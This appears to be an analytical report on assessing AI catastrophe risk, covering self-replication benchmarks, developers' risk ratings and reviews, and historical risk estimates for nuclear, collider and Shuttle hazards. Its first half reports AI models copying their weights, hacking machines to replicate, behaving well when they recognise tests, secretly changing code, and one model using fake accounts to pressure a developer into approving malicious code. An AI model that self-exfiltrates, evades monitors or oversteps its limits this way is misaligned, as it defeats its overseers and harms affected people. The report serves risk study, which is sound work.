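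In 2023 METR gave four simple AI agents 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading, from finding a password in a set of files to setting up a language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Two years later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 20 families of tasks covering the main parts of replication. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. That number fell to 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks.

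A model that succeeds 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Outside a test, the failed attempts might alert someone.

In RepliBench, models could copy weights out of systems with simple security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. The researchers had told the model that the weights were its own. Neither result shows that a model could steal its real weights from a developer with strong security, although this obstacle doesn't exist for models that anyone can download.

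Models in RepliBench could also rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled with the identity checks that real providers use. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models still could not pass such checks reliably. Taking over other people's computers would avoid the checks, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported in May that models can break into machines and copy themselves onto them, including in a chain across distant locations. But the largest models need groups of specialised chips, which few easily hacked computers have.

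A model that rents its computers also needs an income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a system as economically self-funded once its expected revenue covers costs such as computing and storage. If one copy needs eight chips at $2 an hour each, it has to earn about $11,700 a month to stay online.

### Copying once and surviving

A replication test usually ends when a working copy is running, so a model could pass it whether or not its copies would last outside the test. To last, copies must start new ones faster than people shut them down. Suppose people shut down 20 percent of copies each month. If each copy starts an average of 0.3 new ones a month, the population grows by 10 percent a month and triples in a year. If each starts only 0.1, the population shrinks by 10 percent a month, and less than a third of it is left after a year.

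Some newer tests include opposition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent has deployed. This is closer to real conditions, but an automated process doesn't investigate, warn other companies or call the police. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* found that models had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings and could not yet operate alone for long periods. It also found that the gap between these demonstrations and robust persistence remained large.

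That judgement came before several stronger models. In June, METR (2026) tested one of them, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it prioritised poorly in an open-ended research task. Such mistakes would also make it hard for the model to survive for months against people trying to shut it down, but these tests did not measure survival.

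A model might avoid most of the obstacles by running without permission on its developer's computers, where it would not need money or an account. This is known as rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's February risk report lists eight routes to catastrophe. One is "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies itself out and runs independently. Others include rogue deployment inside the company, poisoning the training data of future models and undermining safety research. Anthropic gave an overall rating for all eight.

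In February, Anthropic said that the likelihood of this sort of harm depends on what models can do and how people use them. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, the company would consider the harm very unlikely. If models did such work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, it would consider the harm "highly plausible". The likelihood would then also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. These conditions roughly match capability, opportunity, propensity and the chance that nobody intervenes.

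Anthropic first published a rating of this kind in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, covered the models in use that summer. The ratings since then have been:

| Assessment | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Models then deployed | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
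| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2" | "Low" |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Low" |

In April, Anthropic also said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risks low. Mowshowitz (2026), writing about the latest model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk was still low in November.

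The August report assesses misalignment, which under Anthropic's definition covers processing inside a model that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company has set for the model. As thezvi explains, the report multiplies the chance that a given type of misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably can't plan and act harmfully without leaving evidence. If that claim about their capabilities is wrong, several of the other claims fail too.

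According to thezvi, the report's separate claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the uncertainty to incidents in cybersecurity tests. Another part of the report rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and thezvi points out that the total could not be lower than that.

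The August rating rose even though its threat model excluded honest mistakes, which February's had included for high-stakes situations. thezvi objects that a model can do great harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Replication is a good example. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests whether agents copy themselves when asked to balance the load on a group of servers, a task that gives them a practical reason to make copies. An assessor who counted only hostile intentions would underestimate propensity in such cases.

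Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The fourth, from January, was found only in August because that search had missed the set of transcripts containing it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

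thezvi takes the delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a model trying to escape. For harms that can be undone, Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts and that monitors would probably catch at least one. This argument is weaker for self-exfiltration, because one success may be enough. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of success, and otherwise nothing happens. The developer has an 80 percent chance (20/25) of catching the model before it escapes. If a more capable model has a 20 percent chance of success and only a 5 percent chance of detection, the developer's chance falls to 20 percent. Anthropic expects to catch and contain an escape, but thezvi is unconvinced that it can reliably prevent one in future and sees no reason to assume that the harm from a model like Model 2 would be limited.

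### METR's review

METR examined Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also gave "low" as their best guess of the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as developers intend. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

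The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback.

A low rating that depends on limited capability can become invalid as capability grows, even if propensity and safeguards stay the same. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that present models have the capability. Suppose the evidence about propensity and safeguards is so poor that the chance of a catastrophe, given the capability, could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent. The overall risk is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500. Once a model certainly has the capability, the same evidence gives a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5. A developer that waits until then to improve its evidence will have to decide whether to use the model while the range is still that wide.

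Kinniment and colleagues found that the limits of models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so an assessor may learn late that the main reason for a low rating no longer holds.

### When a model can recognise a test

As models become more capable, tests may also reveal less about their propensity to replicate. A model that would copy itself in real use might recognise that it is being tested and not do so. Testers would then record a low propensity because the model can recognise tests, and the evidence for capability and propensity would no longer be independent.

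Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous propensity. If it does, and it does not recognise the test, the test reveals the propensity nine times out of ten. If it recognises the test, it always behaves well. A model without the propensity always passes. After a pass, the assessor's probabilities are:

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that the model is dangerous after a pass | Chance that it can replicate | Chance of both |
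|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 80% | 3.7% |

The capability is 80 times as likely in the bottom row as in the top row, but the chance of both capability and propensity is about 700 times as large. An assessor who updated only the capability estimate and kept propensity at 0.5 percent would get 0.4 percent in the bottom row, about a ninth of the correct figure.

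Anthropic has seen some of this behaviour. According to a news story on the trading platform Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or a test, and this had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, generally making it more compliant. But in the cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told that nothing was real, so it may have gone further than it would in a setting it treated as real.

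### Realistic tests and real behaviour

Anthropic replied that evaluation awareness was not preventing it from learning about important problems in Opus 4.6. It had improved its tests, used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and observed the model in pilot use. These checks are a good reason to give a pass some weight, since a model would have to conceal its propensity in several settings. But they work best when testers find something, because a pass cannot show that a model will never behave badly. In July, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues showed that models can behave badly in some circumstances. They described leading models in simulated high-stakes jobs secretly changing code, helping with fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes.

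OpenAI tries to predict a model's behaviour by simulating its deployment before release. *the perilous state of frontier ai* cites OpenAI's June results, in which the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. These predictions are far more precise than any estimate of human attackers, but the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model handled a billion messages a month and did something dangerous once in 10 million, it would do so about 100 times a month, too rarely for the simulation to measure.

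Rates from ordinary use can also mislead because most conversations offer no opportunity for a serious incident. Four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate for Mythos 5 when AISI asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

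Neither figure measures a propensity to replicate. The AISI result shows how often one model overstepped its limits while pursuing an assigned task, under conditions that made this easy. But the formula requires a rate per opportunity, and the 43 runs come closer to providing one than the millions of transcripts do. On replication itself, the *Self-Replicate* paper notes that leading AI agents have already attempted to copy themselves in controlled tests.

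Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models recognising the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a similar problem with developers' alignment benchmarks, since training may have taught models to score well without making them safer. Cotra finds no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control.

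Until such a method exists, an assessor can ignore a pass and keep the original 5 percent if testers cannot show that the model fails to recognise their tests. In the bottom row of the table, this gives a 4 percent chance that the model is both dangerous and able to replicate, close to the correct 3.7 percent. The original 5 percent is still a judgement, and the assessor needs evidence for it from outside the tests.

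## How past judgments about unprecedented technologies turned out

An assessor who cannot rely on tests of a model's propensity has to start from a judgement, such as the 5 percent in the last example. With no earlier cases to count, physicists and engineers similarly had to judge whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They also estimated how often nuclear reactors would melt down and how often a Space Shuttle would be lost, and those two estimates can be checked against later accidents.

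### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a talk in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine" (as quoted in The Times, reproduced by Today in Science History). He limited the claim to the methods and knowledge that physicists had at the time, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, though people often quote it as a prediction that nuclear power was impossible. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among the physicists who agreed with him.

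Rutherford gave no probability. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired accelerated protons at atoms. These experiments used far more energy than the reactions released, so he was right about that method. The same month, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a different one. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those could strike further nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. The proton experiments could not show whether this would work, but Szilard did not yet know of an element that would behave this way.

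German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Edward Teller, who later worked on the hydrogen bomb, recalls in an interview on Web of Stories that in late January 1939 nobody knew whether the splitting released extra neutrons. Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work on the subject secret. When Isidor Rabi told Enrico Fermi this, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". He meant 10 percent, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if people might die of it.

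If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells this exchange, which comes from Szilard's later recollections, not a record made at the time. The story does not explain how Fermi arrived at 10 percent. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) describes how the two men worked together at Columbia University in 1939 and 1940 to find out whether a chain reaction was feasible. Fermi's team achieved one in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's talk.

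Fermi's estimate would get a poor Brier score of 0.81, but a single outcome cannot show that it was unreasonable. It was also high enough to justify experiments that could settle the question. Fermi and Szilard disagreed more about what to do in the meantime. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

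### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Before the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb in July 1945, physicists considered whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out the argument against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in LA-602, a report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. The report records their reasoning, but it dates from 1946, after the Trinity test, so the decision to go ahead with the test cannot have been based on it. It compares the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy that fast-moving electrons would radiate away. Where the physicists were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every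 time they collided with enough energy, and that the products would leave all their energy in the surrounding air.

Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. But by the report's figures, heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would take the energy of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, while the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the radiation would also carry off extra energy from the electrons.

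LA-602 gives no probability of catastrophe. Konopinski and colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but mentioned a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

The number usually attached to Trinity comes from a 1959 magazine interview. Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped it if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance had turned out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could have calculated such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem. Bethe replied through an intermediary that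 Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he probably did give Buck the figure.

If Compton meant the figure of three in a million seriously, he was also judging how much risk to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Nothing in LA-602 could have shown whether that risk was acceptable.

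### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to think that such particles could not exist or that RHIC could not make them, but they also calculated limits on the risk from astronomical evidence.

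The reasoning resembles the valve calculation at the start of this report. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If these natural collisions amount to a million runs of the collider and the Moon is still there, the chance of disaster in one run is below about 3 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. This works only if the natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones. A strangelet that a cosmic ray made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up harmlessly, while one from two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest. One group therefore also used the rate at which stars explode, and each group gave different limits for different assumptions. Kent converted some of them into expected deaths, using a world population of 6 billion:

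| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Upper limit on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

At first both groups presented limits like these as reassuring on their own. The group that based its limit on exploding stars wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Its limit was 2 in 100 million for each ten-year period, and over 50 million such periods that limit no longer excludes near-certain destruction. In an early version of its calculations, the other group described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism it revised its paper and declined to say what risk would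 be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

Kent calculated that, to be consistent with radiation safety policy, even people who placed no value on future generations should accept a risk of no more than about 1 in a million billion a year. The main upper limit on the risk derived from exploding stars is about 2 million times as high. He stressed that such limits are not estimates of the risk. The absence of a disaster shows that the risk is below some value, but not how far below. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* also examines how the limits could fail to apply at all to strangelets with particular properties.

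Similar arguments preceded the start of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no probability that the LHC would create a dangerous black hole, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, told an Oxford conference that the chance was below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The paper argues that such a number means little, because the chance that the physicists made a mistake is much higher.

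### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument for safety is sound. A risk report gives the probability of *X* if *A* is true, but a reader needs the probability of *X* whether or not *A* is true:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

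Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. It would still be about one in a million if the reported risk had been 1 in 10⁴⁰, because almost all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw.

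Ord and colleagues give evidence that the chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests the figure would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think risk assessors could plausibly make a mistake in one of every 1,000 simple calculations. At that rate, an assessment with 50 unchecked calculations would have about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one mistake.

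"Probing the Improbable", a 2010 paper on estimating very small risks, recommends checking an argument in three parts: the general theory, the model that applies it and the calculations. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another's treated them as metric. The error was in the calculations, not in the theory of gravity or the model of the spacecraft's path. A second, independent argument also helps. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Suppose the risk of disaster is one in a billion if at least one argument is sound, and one in a thousand if both are flawed. The total risk is then about two in a billion, compared with about one in a million if there were only one argument.

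The least supported number in the formula is the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand for illustration. If it were one in a billion, a flaw in the argument would make no difference to the total, and an assessor often has little evidence for either value. The correction therefore shows what a tiny estimate depends on but does not provide a reliable replacement.

The correction also matters much less for larger probabilities, where it might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Someone could object that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone can make almost any activity unacceptable by claiming that it could do enough damage. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this problem irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

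A developer's low risk rating can depend on an argument that might be wrong. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk from a novel weapon at 1 in 50,000 because tests found no sign that its model has the necessary capability. If there is a 5 percent chance that the tests missed the capability, and the yearly risk in that case is 1 in 200, the overall yearly risk is about 1 in 3,700. That moves the hazard up one band in the matrix from Wisakanto and colleagues.

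### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

American officials considered a study of reactor accidents in the early 1970s, when earlier estimates of the probability of such accidents had been wildly inconsistent. One of the officials, Stephen Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The project went ahead under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 60 people and a budget of about $4 million.

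The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, whose methods several AI risk assessors now imitate. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the valve calculation, that record could rule out only melting rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team combined failure rates for pumps, valves and operators to estimate that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. It judged this estimate accurate to within a factor of about five, which put the true probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. The team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every kind of accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

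According to the study's summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident with 1,000 deaths as a meteorite was to kill 1,000 people in an American city. Critics in Congress and elsewhere objected, and the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised Rasmussen's method but could not tell whether his team's estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. The data were poor, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the team had not dealt adequately with single causes that disable several safety systems at once. On the other hand, the team had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer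 Report, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but said nobody could measure whether they were.

In January 1979 the commission accepted these criticisms. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

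The accident at Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation, as Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, explains in *The Reactor Safety Study*. Most people had worried about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks and operators' mistakes contributed significantly to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. The team's method had identified an important weakness, even though the commission had just rejected the study's estimate of the total risk.

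The accident was harder to reconcile with the study's total estimate. A forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, notes that only about 500 reactor-years had passed by then. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time would have been 2.5 percent, or about 12 percent at the top of the study's range. The comparison is not exact because the study had analysed other reactor designs.

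Later estimates varied enormously:

| Source | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's reply to the Lewis review | Not stated separately | About 12 times lower |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 | |
| Worldwide accidents by 2014 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
| Study of American incidents, 1969–1979 | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 | 34 to 90 times higher |

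The lowest estimate comes from Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It put the 1975 study's greatest plausible underestimate at a factor of less than four. The highest estimate comes from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission programme that examined Three Mile Island and near misses, including a serious fire in a plant's electrical cables. This estimate was for severe core damage, which differs slightly from a core melt, and a later Commission report called it controversial. According to the Commission, many of the programme's figures for individual failures agreed with the 1975 study's to within a factor of ten. Experts' estimates of the total still differed by a factor of about a thousand.

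The worldwide figure is the closest to an observed frequency. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) counted three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the 1975 estimate had been exactly right for every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been 4 percent. The record suggests the estimate was too low, but it includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design the 1975 study did not cover. The count treats Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there.

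Benjamin and colleagues also give an early rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, based on the two accidents in the first 4,000. That is ten times the 1975 estimate, but it overstates the risk because the period ends just after an accident.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight had ranged from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

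The higher figures were based on experience. Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many were early failures of new designs, so 1 in 50 seemed fairer for mature rockets. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* observes that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. This is true of the Shuttle itself, but Ullian had a large record of similar rockets, which nobody has for AI-designed pathogens.

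NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. Because the Shuttle carried people, they wrote, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39 percent. The engineers were not right about everything, though. An independent engineer gave the Shuttle's main engines a 1 or 2 percent chance of causing a failure on each flight, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. Neither loss was due to the main engines. If the risk had been 2 percent per flight, the chance of the engines causing no losses in 135 flights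 would have been only about 7 percent.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials took comfort from 24 successful flights. On some of these, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets. The erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that surviving one shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. The flight record was indeed weak evidence of safety, because 24 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

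NASA later estimated the risk of the early flights using what it had learned from the whole programme. It put the chance of losing the Shuttle on its first flight at 1 in 12, according to Benjamin and colleagues. This figure is modelled, not observed, but if the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the first 24 flights would have had only about a 12 percent chance of all succeeding. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after accidents revealed its causes, and it sometimes rose. For example, when NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle and the estimated risk rose by about 80 percent.

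Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that a detailed risk analysis done just before the Challenger accident would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true value, because it would have missed or underrated the dangers that destroyed Challenger and later Columbia.

### Survival and fame

We cannot check Compton's estimate of a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere from the outcome of the Trinity test. If the true chance had been 1 in 10, people would still have survived nine times out of ten, so survival favours a tiny probability over a 1 in 10 probability by only about 1.1 to 1. Even this ratio may overstate the evidence, because anyone able to look back at a possible extinction will find that it did not happen, whatever the risk was.

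The collider reviews partly avoided this problem by using evidence from distant stars. If strangelets had destroyed other stars, people on Earth could have survived and observed it. Reactor and Shuttle accidents also leave people alive to record them, so those two records are much better tests of probability judgements.

The record also overrepresents mistaken dismissals, because they are more likely to become famous. Rutherford's remark is famous because it seems so wrong, and few people collect scientists' dismissals of ideas that went nowhere. Suppose scientists dismiss 1,000 ideas and are wrong about 100 of them. If historians remember half of the mistakes but only 1 in 100 of the correct dismissals, they will remember 50 mistakes and 9 correct dismissals. The scientists will then appear to have been wrong about 85 percent of the time, although their actual error rate was 10 percent.

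Fermi's 10 percent estimate for a nuclear chain reaction is also an example selected by its outcome, since few people would retell the story if uranium had released too few neutrons. The record of AI benchmark forecasts is more informative because forecasters chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Warnings can also overstate a risk, as some forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction probably did.

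The cases also differ in what people had to predict. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way whatever people intend, so a calculation with pessimistic assumptions can set a real limit on what they will do. Cosmic rays had in effect already repeated the collider experiment many times. AI-designed pathogens have no comparable natural record, and would-be attackers can adapt to defences. An estimate of how many people would attempt an attack is closer to Fermi's 10 percent than to the calculation in LA-602. Reactors and Shuttles lie in between, because their risks depended partly on measurable equipment and partly on how operators and managers behaved.

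### What the cases imply for the five answers

Splitting the estimate into parts worked better for finding weaknesses than for calculating an overall probability. Rasmussen's team identified small leaks as a danger before Three Mile Island, and Lewis and colleagues wanted regulators to use the method more widely even though they rejected its margins of error. But a split estimate covers only the routes that someone has listed. In 1933 a careful assessor might have considered every known way to get energy from atoms and given nuclear power almost no chance.

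The reactor record partly supports the use of ranges. The observed rate of 1 in 5,000 lies just inside the range that Rasmussen's team published, even though Lewis and colleagues considered that range too narrow. The Shuttle estimates show how a wide range can mislead. A range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 would have included the true rate or come very close to it, but it would have given the managers' optimism as much weight as Ullian's count of 2,900 flights. Rating the strength of knowledge behind each end would have shown that one was better supported than the other.

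Kent's work on colliders supports setting limits in advance. He wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone proposed to run it, because the physicists had called their results reassuring without comparing them to any standard. Such limits can still be loosened later, as happened with the Shuttle. Aviation regulators treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA began with a similar rule for the Shuttle's main engines, but when cracks appeared it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, arguing that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Feynman accepted that this might be true. The argument for the change was reasonable, but the change still weakened the original commitment, as with Anthropic's new wording for novel weapons.

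Assuming the worst is most useful when the result is still reassuring. Konopinski and colleagues exaggerated the danger at each uncertain step and found that the air would not burn, so they did not need to know exactly how nitrogen behaves. They would have learned much less if the reaction had spread under those assumptions. Szilard correctly assumed that a chain reaction would work, and the main drawback of that assumption was some secrecy. Assuming that an AI model has a dangerous capability can have greater drawbacks, because the safeguards may obstruct useful research for years.

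LA-602 is the best example of a good assessment with no probability. Other physicists could check its assumptions and arithmetic, which they couldn't do with Compton's number. Lewis and colleagues likewise advised analysts with inadequate data to state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressured to quantify what they can't, except by giving bounds. At NASA, however, officials refused to use failure statistics for crewed flights, preferring "engineering judgment". This made it easier to ignore engineers who judged that the Shuttle might fail once in 100 flights.
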